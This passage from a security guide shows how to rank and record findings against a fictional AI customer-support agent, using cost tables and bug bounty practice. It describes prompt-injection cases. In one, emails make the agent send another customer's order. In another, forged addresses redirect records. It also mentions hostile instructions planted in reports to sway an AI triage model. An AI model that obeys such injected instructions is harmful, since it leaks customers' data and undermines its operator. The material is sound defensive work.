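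Finding C, the credential that allows writing, is an easy case. Suppose the reviewers could replace it with a read-only credential for 500 euros, while a search for ways to exploit it would cost 3,000. Fixing is then cheaper than testing, whatever *p* and *L* are. If tampering with the orders would cost 40,000 euros, fixing is also cheaper than leaving the credential alone, as long as there is more than a 1.25 per cent chance that an outsider could use it.

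Finding D is harder. Suppose the thief could take 2 million euros and there is a one in ten chance that someone tries this year, so *L* is 200,000 euros. The reviewers guess that the chain has a 2 per cent chance of working. Redesigning how the two agents share information would cost 40,000 euros, and attacking rough copies of both agents for a few days would cost 2,000 euros.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
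|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 2% × 200,000 | 4,000 |
| Fix it | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Run a perfect test | 2,000 + 2% × 40,000 | 2,800 |
| Run a test that misses half | 2,000 + 1% × 40,000 + 1% × 200,000 | 4,400 |

A perfect test would be the best choice, but attacks on rough copies would be far from perfect. If they missed half of real weaknesses, the test would cost 400 euros more than doing nothing. The test would have to detect at least 62.5 per cent of real weaknesses to be worth its price.

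The reviewers can do better by first spending an hour, or perhaps 100 euros, on reading the finance agent's permissions. Suppose there is an even chance that it has access to the support agent's notes. If it has no access, the chain is broken and the reviewers can stop. If it has access, *p* doubles to 4 per cent, leaving the finding costs 8,000 euros, and the imperfect test costs 6,800. The expected cost of this plan is

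100 + 0.5 × 6,800 = 3,500

That is less than the 4,000 euros that doing nothing costs. The same unreliable test is now worth running because the reviewers pay for it only when it is more likely to find something.

### How far wrong the estimates can be

The 2 per cent in finding D is a guess, and another reviewer could easily have said 1 or 5 per cent. The next table shows how the expected costs change with this estimate if everything else stays the same.

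| Chance that the chain works | Leave | Fix | Perfect test | Test that misses half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| 2% | 4,000 | 40,000 | 2,800 | 4,400 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 40% | 80,000 | 40,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 |

If the chain has a 1 per cent chance of working, even a perfect test is not worth paying for, but at 5 per cent the poor test is worth running. At 40 per cent, the company should skip the poor test and pay for the fix. Nobody can distinguish 1 per cent from 5 per cent for a chain that nobody has tried, so the table can't be used to decide whether to run the 2,000-euro test. It does show that the 40,000-euro fix is premature, because the chance would have to be ten times higher than the guess before the fix cost less than leaving the finding alone.

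The formula also ignores false alarms. If the test copy is missing a safeguard, as in Intigriti's firewall example, the company could pay for a fix it doesn't need. For finding D, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would add about 1,960 euros to the cost of using the perfect test, bringing it to 4,760 euros, more than the cost of doing nothing. When a fix is expensive, it makes sense to have someone repeat a successful test before the company pays for the fix.

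A fix can also be incomplete. Suppose finding B would cost 60,000 euros if it is real, and the reviewers are 95 per cent sure it is. A 200-euro filter that prevented half the loss would still leave an expected loss of 28,500 euros. A lookup that returns only the sender's orders is a much better choice, even though it costs 4,000 euros.

The estimate of *L* should include harm to other people. If a customer's address reaches someone who wants to hurt them, most of the harm falls on the customer, and a company that counted only its own fines and lost sales would fix too little.

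### Harm that nobody can undo

Finding D has an expected cost of 4,000 euros, but the company will lose either nothing or around 2 million euros. A large company can treat this as one gamble among many, but a small one might go bankrupt even though the expected cost is low.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. They add that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

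Irreversibility alone is too broad a test, because almost every leak is irreversible. Even an email revealing one customer's sock order can't be recalled once a stranger has read it. The exception should cover only harm that is both impossible to undo and too large for the company, or the person harmed, to absorb. For such a finding, the team should first run any quick checks that could rule the harm out. If they don't, it should limit the damage, even if a guessed low probability makes the calculation favour leaving the finding alone.

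Such a limit can cost much less than a full fix. For finding D, the bank could refuse to send more than 20,000 euros a day to accounts the company has never paid before. The chain might still work, but if the finance team checked its payments every morning, the thief would get only a small fraction of the 2 million.

### Four outcomes for a finding

Each finding needs a decision that someone can act on. There are four:

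- *Fix now* applies when someone has shown real harm, or when a fix is cheap compared with the expected loss. It includes limits that make an attack harmless without settling whether it would have worked.
- *Test by a date* applies when the result would change the decision and the test is worth its price. The team should agree in advance what happens if nobody has run the test by then, such as switching off the tool in question. Otherwise, the finding can sit in a queue for a year, which is the same as leaving it.
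- *Watch with a named trigger* applies when neither a fix nor a test is worth the money yet. The trigger has to be an event that someone will notice, such as a change to the finance agent's permissions. "If the risk increases" is too vague to prompt anyone to act.
- *Close with reasons* applies when the evidence contradicts the finding, or when the harm would be trivial even if the finding were true.

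Al Haddad and colleagues used SSVC's four instructions in their experiments. These instructions specify how quickly an organisation should respond to a flaw, but none of them is to check whether the flaw is real.

The agent's logs can supply some of the triggers. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls could reveal one early. If the payment service suddenly rejected five refunds from the support agent, someone should look at the emails the agent had just read.

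Closing a finding should require evidence, because a real weakness is unlikely to be reviewed again once it is closed. Splunk's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports, Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes an AI-assisted review process that requires positive proof before anyone can label a report a duplicate, a false alarm or the result of a customer's own settings. Two AI reviewers check the code separately, and an unresolved disagreement prevents a verdict. The process also treats every report as untrusted text, because a report could contain a prompt injection that tells the reviewing model to dismiss it.

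### The six findings in order

The next table gives invented estimates for every finding except E. The last column divides expected loss by the cost of the fix. If losses build up steadily while the work goes on and costs reflect working time, fixing the findings in order from the highest ratio to the lowest keeps the total loss smallest.

| Finding | Chance it is real | Loss if real | Expected loss | Cost of fix | Fix pays above | Loss avoided per euro |
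|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 95% | 60,000 | 57,000 | 4,000 | 6.7% | 14 |
| C | 10% | 40,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 1.25% | 8 |
| F | 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 3% | 6.7 |
| A | 40% | 30,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 10% | 4 |
| D | 2% | 200,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 20% | 0.1 |

C and D have the same expected loss, so a ranking by expected loss alone would rank them equally, even though one costs 500 euros to remove and the other 40,000.

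Most of these decisions would stay the same even if the guessed probabilities were far off. The chance for C could be nearly eight times lower than the guess, and the chance for A four times lower, before the fix stopped paying for itself. Reviewers who can't agree on a probability should therefore ask whether it is above the figure in the "Fix pays above" column, which is often a much easier question.

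B comes first because it is the only finding with demonstrated harm. The company should change the order lookup to return only the sender's own orders. Until then, an employee could approve any reply that contains order details.

**C and F come next** because neither needs proof of exploitation, and a developer can fix both in about a day by replacing the credential and putting the 100-euro refund limit into code.

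**A needs a limit on recipients**, so that the agent can write only to the address on the customer's order. This fix costs more than the previous two because some customers write from a new address, and an employee would have to answer them. It is still better to make the fix without testing first. If a test cost 1,000 euros and were perfect, testing first would have an expected cost of 2,200 euros, compared with 3,000 for the fix. But that advantage disappears if the test misses a real weakness more than about 7 per cent of the time, and no series of test emails could guarantee a miss rate that low.

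Fixing B first reduces the remaining loss from A. An attacker could no longer ask for a stranger's orders from an ordinary address, but could still forge a customer's address and tell the agent to send that customer's records elsewhere. The limit on recipients would block this attack. If the remaining loss were 10,000 euros instead of 30,000, the limit would still be worth slightly more than it costs.

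**Finding E can wait for the next regular release** because the agent never calls the library's vulnerable function. Until the company installs the new version, it should watch for any change that adds a call to that function. The reviewers can close the finding once the update is in place.

Finding D ranks last for a full fix, but someone should read the finance agent's permissions this week, because the check takes only an hour. If the agent has no access to the notes, the reviewers can close this chain and give their reason. If it has access, they should test another link in the chain. If nobody has time for the check, the finding stays on watch, and the reviewers should return to it if either agent's permissions change.

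| Place | Finding | Outcome | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Fix now | Restrict the order lookup to the sender's orders |
| 2 | C | Fix now | Replace the credential with a read-only one |
| 3 | F | Fix now | Put the refund limit in code |
| 4 | A | Fix now | Restrict outgoing mail to the address on the order |
| 5 | E | Watch | Update the library at the next release, and act at once if the code starts to call the function |
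| 6 | D | Test by a date | Read the finance agent's permissions this week |

### What would change the order

Finding D could move from last place to first within an hour. Suppose the reviewers learn that the finance agent can read the notes but doesn't need to. Confirming that link would double the expected loss to 8,000 euros, but removing the access might cost only 500. The fix would then avoid 16 euros of loss for each euro spent, slightly more than the fix for B. The 40,000-euro redesign was expensive because the reviewers had assumed that the two agents needed to share information.

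The decision on A depends on how many customers write from new addresses. If the extra work for employees raised the cost of the limit to 15,000 euros, that would exceed the expected loss of 12,000 euros. A test that missed half of real weaknesses would have an expected cost of 10,000 euros, so A would become a finding to test by a set date.

B would rank below C, F and A if the order system were old and changing the lookup cost 40,000 euros, because the fix would then avoid only about 1.4 euros of loss per euro spent. Someone has already shown the harm, so the company should still not leave the agent as it is while the fix waits. It could remove the agent's access to the order lookup and have employees answer questions about orders.

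Finding F would no longer hold if the payment service had its own 100-euro limit. The reviewers could check this by requesting 150 euros from the test copy's payment service without involving the model. If the service rejected the request and the live one had the same setting, they could close the finding.

Finding E would become the most urgent if a new version of the agent called the vulnerable function with text from an email, because the exploit is already public. The company should then take that version out of service until it has updated the library, without waiting for anyone to demonstrate the attack.

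## What the record of a finding must contain

The decisions about the support agent depend on details such as how often the test email in finding B worked and which library function in finding E the agent never calls. A developer who works on a finding weeks later needs those details to repeat the test or check the fix. A persuasive summary is a poor substitute for them, especially now that AI tools can write one about a flaw that does not exist.

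### Cheap to write, costly to check

According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the software company received over 1,390 vulnerability reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so checking all of them by hand would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. The engineers spend most of their time on reports that they close as inapplicable or merely informative.

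Elastic therefore built a system in which a language model assesses each report and a separate review challenges the result. A person still makes every final decision. The system costs about 2 dollars per report and agreed with the engineers' decisions on 85 per cent of 764 past reports. Elastic does not say how many of the 764 were valid, so that figure is hard to interpret. If engineers had rejected 80 per cent of them, a system that rejected everything would have agreed 80 per cent of the time. Elastic also tuned the system's rules on its archive of more than 3,300 reports, which probably included the 764, and has not yet published results for new reports.

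About half of Elastic's attempts to reproduce reported attacks failed to confirm the finding. Often the researcher had tested an old version, and in other cases the supposed flaw was normal behaviour under the researcher's settings. An engineer with a record of the version and settings could have spotted many of these cases without running anything.

The open-source project curl, whose code transfers data on billions of devices, stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the reward programme had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. But in 2025 the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15 per cent to below 5. One report he examines in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) named a nonexistent function and included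 made-up output from a debugging tool.

Invented flaws are no longer curl's main problem. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 per cent of them were again real vulnerabilities. Developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain much of the recovery. Stenberg wrote in his weekly newsletter that curl received about ten reports a day for part of October. Each one takes hours or days to process, and the better ones take longer.

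Google still has trouble with false reports. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) says the company stopped accepting reports about flaws in its open-source products after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says its main reward programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long.

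Extra length makes a report slower to check without making it better evidence. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the software auditing company SRLabs, recommends that nobody start work on a finding until it comes with a minimal reproduction, a failing test, or an argument that traces a route from untrusted input to a sensitive action. Finding A would qualify because it traces such a route. Nobody has tried the attack, so a team that required a working one would have rejected the finding.

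### Fields that every finding needs

| Field | What to write | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who could do what to whom, and by what route | Naming a type of attack but no harm |
| Component and authority | The part at fault and whose permissions it uses | Blaming "the AI" when a tool returns too much data |
| Entry point | Where the attacker's text gets in and who can put it there | Writing only "external input" |
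| Preconditions | Settings, accounts, knowledge or user actions the attack needs | Omitting a setting that only the test copy had |
| Capability shown | What an attacker can do immediately after using the weakness | Including the attacker's later steps |
| Effect observed | What happened in the test | Treating a harmless test effect as the worst case |
| Consequences only claimed | Further harm that nobody has shown | Counting this harm in the severity |
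| Unknowns | Facts that could change the grade or the decision | Leaving the field blank |
| Evidence grade | A number from 0 to 5 and what the reviewer examined | Raising the grade because the harm is severe |
| Decision | Fix, test, watch or close, with the reason | "Monitor" without a trigger |
| Owner | One person who can carry out the decision | A shared mailbox |
| Review date | The day on which the owner will look again | "As needed" |

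Most of the first eight fields follow the report structure that Feng and colleagues tested in *Narratives Mislead*. The last four let a company manage the finding after the review.

Preconditions matter more now that working demonstrations are easier to produce. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that AI models now build strange sequences of options that cause unexpected behaviour but that no real program is likely to use, so fixing the flaw is unlikely to protect anyone. Elastic's system checks who the attacker would realistically be, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the attack needs an unusual setting. If only the support agent's administrator could carry out an attack, and the administrator can already read every order, the finding adds little.

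A separate field for claimed consequences helps readers judge the evidence for themselves. In over 30 per cent of analyses, early versions of Elastic's system adopted the reporter's language without checking it. The company regards this as the largest source of wrong decisions by both people and models.

The entry under unknowns should be specific enough for someone to settle. For finding D, it should be "Can the finance team's agent read the support agent's notes?", which the owner can answer in an hour, and not a useless note such as "More research needed."

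### What to add for an agent

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its code, so its record needs several further fields:

- the model's exact version and settings
- the operator's instructions
- the tools and their permissions
- the contents of the agent's memory at the start of each run
- the success criterion
- the number of runs and successes
- the traces, with secrets removed

Suppliers often offer a general model name that always refers to their latest version. A reviewer who writes down only that name won't be able to tell later which model the test used. The record must contain the dated version name if the supplier provides one, and otherwise at least the date of the test. Reviewers should also save a copy of the operator's instructions rather than a link to the current file, because the file may change.

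The agent's memory is easy to leave out of the record because it does not appear in the agent's configuration. If notes from earlier runs helped an attack succeed, a tester who starts with empty notes could get a much lower success rate and wrongly conclude that the weakness is gone.

Traces often contain passwords, access tokens and customer details. Reviewers should remove these, but replacing each one with the word "removed" can destroy the evidence. In finding B, a reader has to see that the order in the reply belonged to someone other than the sender. Consistent labels such as "customer 1" and "customer 2" preserve that fact without revealing a name. Test copies with invented customers avoid most of the problem, though their traces may still contain working credentials.

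A record of a prompt injection usually includes the working attack text. If a company later asks an AI tool to summarise or sort its records, the tool may follow the instructions in that text. Elastic considers hostile instructions in a report the most likely attack on its triage system, so it prevents the model that reads the reports from taking outside actions. Separate software posts the model's conclusions as internal comments. Reviewers can also keep the attack text in a restricted file and describe it in ordinary words in the main record.

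### Finding B in full

An actual team would already know details such as dates and version numbers. Those in the record below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Entry for finding B |
|---|---|
| Claim | Anyone who can email the support agent can make it send them another customer's order |
| Component and authority | The order lookup, which uses the agent's database credential and returns any customer's orders |
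| Entry point | The body of an incoming email |
| Preconditions | An email account and the name of another customer |
| Capability shown | Reading other customers' orders |
| Effect observed | The test copy emailed an invented customer's order to the tester |
| Consequences only claimed | Identity theft using the names and addresses in orders |
| Model and settings | Supplier's version of 1 September 2026, at the live agent's temperature |
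| Instructions and tools | Release 31, with the live agent's instructions and permissions, a separate mailbox and an order database of invented customers |
| Memory | Empty at the start of each run |
| Success criterion | The reply contains the unique code of an order that does not belong to the sender |
| Runs and successes | 50 runs of one email, 3 successes (6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.3 to 16.5) |
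| Traces | All 50 runs, with labels in place of credentials, and the email's text in a restricted file |
| Unknowns | Whether the agent also discloses orders when the email contains no hostile instruction, whether the rate differs between customers, and whether anyone has done this to the live agent |
| Evidence grade | 4, from a test on a copy on 9 November 2026 |
| Decision | Fix now by making the lookup return only the sender's orders. Until then, an employee approves every reply that contains order details |
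| Owner | Lead developer of the order system |
| Review date | 23 November 2026, when the owner will ask the lookup directly for another customer's order |

A weaker report of the same test might read like this:

> The support agent has a critical prompt injection vulnerability. Testing confirmed that attackers can hijack it by email and steal the customer database, which could lead to identity theft, regulatory fines and severe reputational damage. We recommend strengthening the system prompt.

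The testers saw the agent disclose one order at a time, so the claim of database theft is exaggerated. The missing numbers would cause a more practical problem, because a developer might try the email five times, see no success and close the finding as not reproducible. With the full record, the developer would expect about three successes in 50 runs.

The recommendation is also poor. New wording in the instructions might lower the success rate, but the lookup would still return any customer's order when the model called it. The full record identifies the lookup as the component at fault, which makes the better fix fairly obvious. The owner can also use the record to check that fix without running the model.

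### What vendors ask outsiders to show

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, sets evidence requirements for reports about the company's own AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). If a researcher reports that third-party text can hijack someone's agent and cause harm or leak sensitive information, the attack must be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time. Reports of other potentially harmful actions by an agent must show "plausible and material harm".

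At 6 per cent, finding B would fall far short of OpenAI's minimum. The rule is reasonable for a company that has to check many outside reports, because an attack that works half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten runs. But it is a poor guide to danger, because an attacker can send more emails. OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether a series of messages could count as one attack. A company that reviews its own agent already has the test copy and the traces, so it has little reason to ignore an attack that falls below the minimum.

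A minimum success rate also means little without a minimum number of runs. An attack that succeeds 30 per cent of the time in the long run has about a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in at least two of four runs, so a researcher could honestly report it as meeting the 50 per cent rule.

Google's AI reward programme gives more weight to harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that researchers must verify their own reports and demonstrate a clear threat in plain language. According to SecurityWeek, the highest basic reward is $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and stealing sensitive data can earn up to $15,000.

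OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its restrictions, though the company sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds. Google also excluded them when it first offered rewards for AI flaws. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm to users hard to assess, and that duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify. For any claim about an agent, it is useful to check whether the harm reaches anyone besides the user who caused it. If a customer persuades the support agent to write a rude poem, only that customer receives it. In finding B, the victim is a customer who may never have written to the agent.

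Reviewers will soon have more good examples to copy. Google plans to publish reports submitted from December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, once it has fixed the flaws they describe. These reports will show what convinced Google's reviewers, but they will not include weaker reports that turned out to be useful warnings.

### Negative results and accepted risks

A team that deletes a finding after disproving it will probably have to disprove it again. This is more likely now that several people can run similar AI tools on the same code and report the same supposed flaw. Stenberg wants every report to curl published eventually, with the invalid ones clearly marked. Under the system he describes in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), curl's developers label each new public report for assessment and change the label to "vuln:NONE" if they find no vulnerability. They will look again if someone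 makes a convincing argument.

VEX, the format in which suppliers state whether a known flaw affects a product, provides standard wording for some negative results. The possible answers are affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation, and there are five standard reasons for "not affected":

| VEX reason | What it would mean for the library in finding E |
|---|---|
| Component not present | The agent does not include the library |
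| Vulnerable code not present | The agent includes a version of the library without the vulnerable function |
| Vulnerable code not in the execution path | The function is there, but the agent never calls it |
| Attacker cannot control the vulnerable code | The agent calls the function, but no attacker can influence how |
| Built-in protections already exist | The agent calls the function, but existing controls prevent the attack |

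Finding E fits the third reason. But a VEX label is only a claim, so the record also needs the evidence behind it, including which release the reviewers searched and how much of the code they covered. If they searched only the agent's own code, they should list the rest as unknown.

Each of the five reasons describes something that is missing or something that blocks the attack. None covers a flaw that testers tried and failed to exploit, so the two failed attempts in finding F would not justify a "not affected" label. The reviewers should record the wording of both attempts, the amounts requested, and that the refusal came from the model. Once the 100-euro limit is in code, they can use the last reason, with a test of the payment tool as evidence.

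An accepted risk is different because the company believes the finding may well be true and decides to live with it. If the limit on recipients in finding A costs too much and the company leaves the agent unchanged, the evidence grade should stay at 2, and the decision should be to watch the finding, not close it. The record should include the expected loss, the cost of the rejected fix, an expiry date and the name of the person who accepted the risk. That person should be someone who answers for the loss, such as the head of customer support, because a developer who is short of time has a reason to accept risks that other people will bear.

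### Changes that reopen a record

A review date catches slow changes, but some changes should reopen a finding on the day they happen. For the support agent, once the planned fixes are in place, the main ones are these:

| Change | Findings to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New code in the order lookup | A and B | The lookup's restriction protects against both |
| A new tool that can send data out | A | The limit on recipients covers only mail |
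| A new database credential | C | It may allow writing |
| New permissions for the finance agent | D | It may gain access to the support agent's notes |
| A new release, library or plug-in | E | It may call the vulnerable function |
| New code in the refund tool | F | It may drop or raise the limit |

The table does not list a new model because all these decisions rest on code, permissions or settings. If the company had relied on a model that resisted the test email in finding B, every change of model, settings or instructions would require new tests. Avoiding this retesting is an advantage of controls outside the model that a one-off cost comparison can easily miss.

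People tend to forget such triggers, so software should check them where it can. When developers prepare a release, a script could compare the versions and permissions in each record with the new ones and notify the owner of any record that no longer matches. The script can't detect when a supplier changes a model without changing its name, so for any decision that depends on the model, the owner should repeat a small set of tests on a schedule.

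### A short form for early warnings

Someone in customer support who notices a strange reply cannot supply fifty test runs or the model's version. If the company demands a complete record, that employee may say nothing, and the company could miss the first sign of a real attack. Stenberg has so far rejected charging researchers a small fee for each report, partly out of a similar concern that it would deter some people who had found real flaws.

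Proving a flaw in ordinary software has become easier. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that working demonstrations used to be a complicated part of a reporter's job and now take "a prompt or two". This helps much less with a private agent. An outsider has no test copy, so they could gather fifty runs of finding B only by attacking the live agent fifty times, which could expose real customers' orders. A company that demanded such numbers from outsiders would encourage them to take that risk.

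The company can instead accept warnings through a short form and have its reviewers add the evidence later. The person reporting needs to give only what they saw or suspect, where and when it happened, whether it may still be happening, and how to reach them. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* similarly asks people to explain issues briefly in their own words and not paste long AI-generated explanations. A reviewer then opens a record, usually at grade 0, and looks for a quick check that could raise the grade or contradict the claim. Anything that looks like an attack in progress should go straight to the people who handle incidents.

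This arrangement moves work from reporters to reviewers, who can become overloaded. According to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a Russian news report, the overloaded curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 and asked researchers to hold their findings until August, which delayed valid reports along with the rest.

A company's own employees are unlikely to send ten warnings a day, so the short form should be manageable for internal reports. If the company also invites reports from the public, it can use the same form and have reviewers start with submissions that include a reproduction or a traced route. The others should stay open at grade 0 until someone has time to check them. If there are too many to check, reviewers can search them for several independent descriptions of the same behaviour. For example, if three customers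 each complain of receiving a stranger's order, reviewers should check the logs promptly, even if the customers know nothing about prompt injection.
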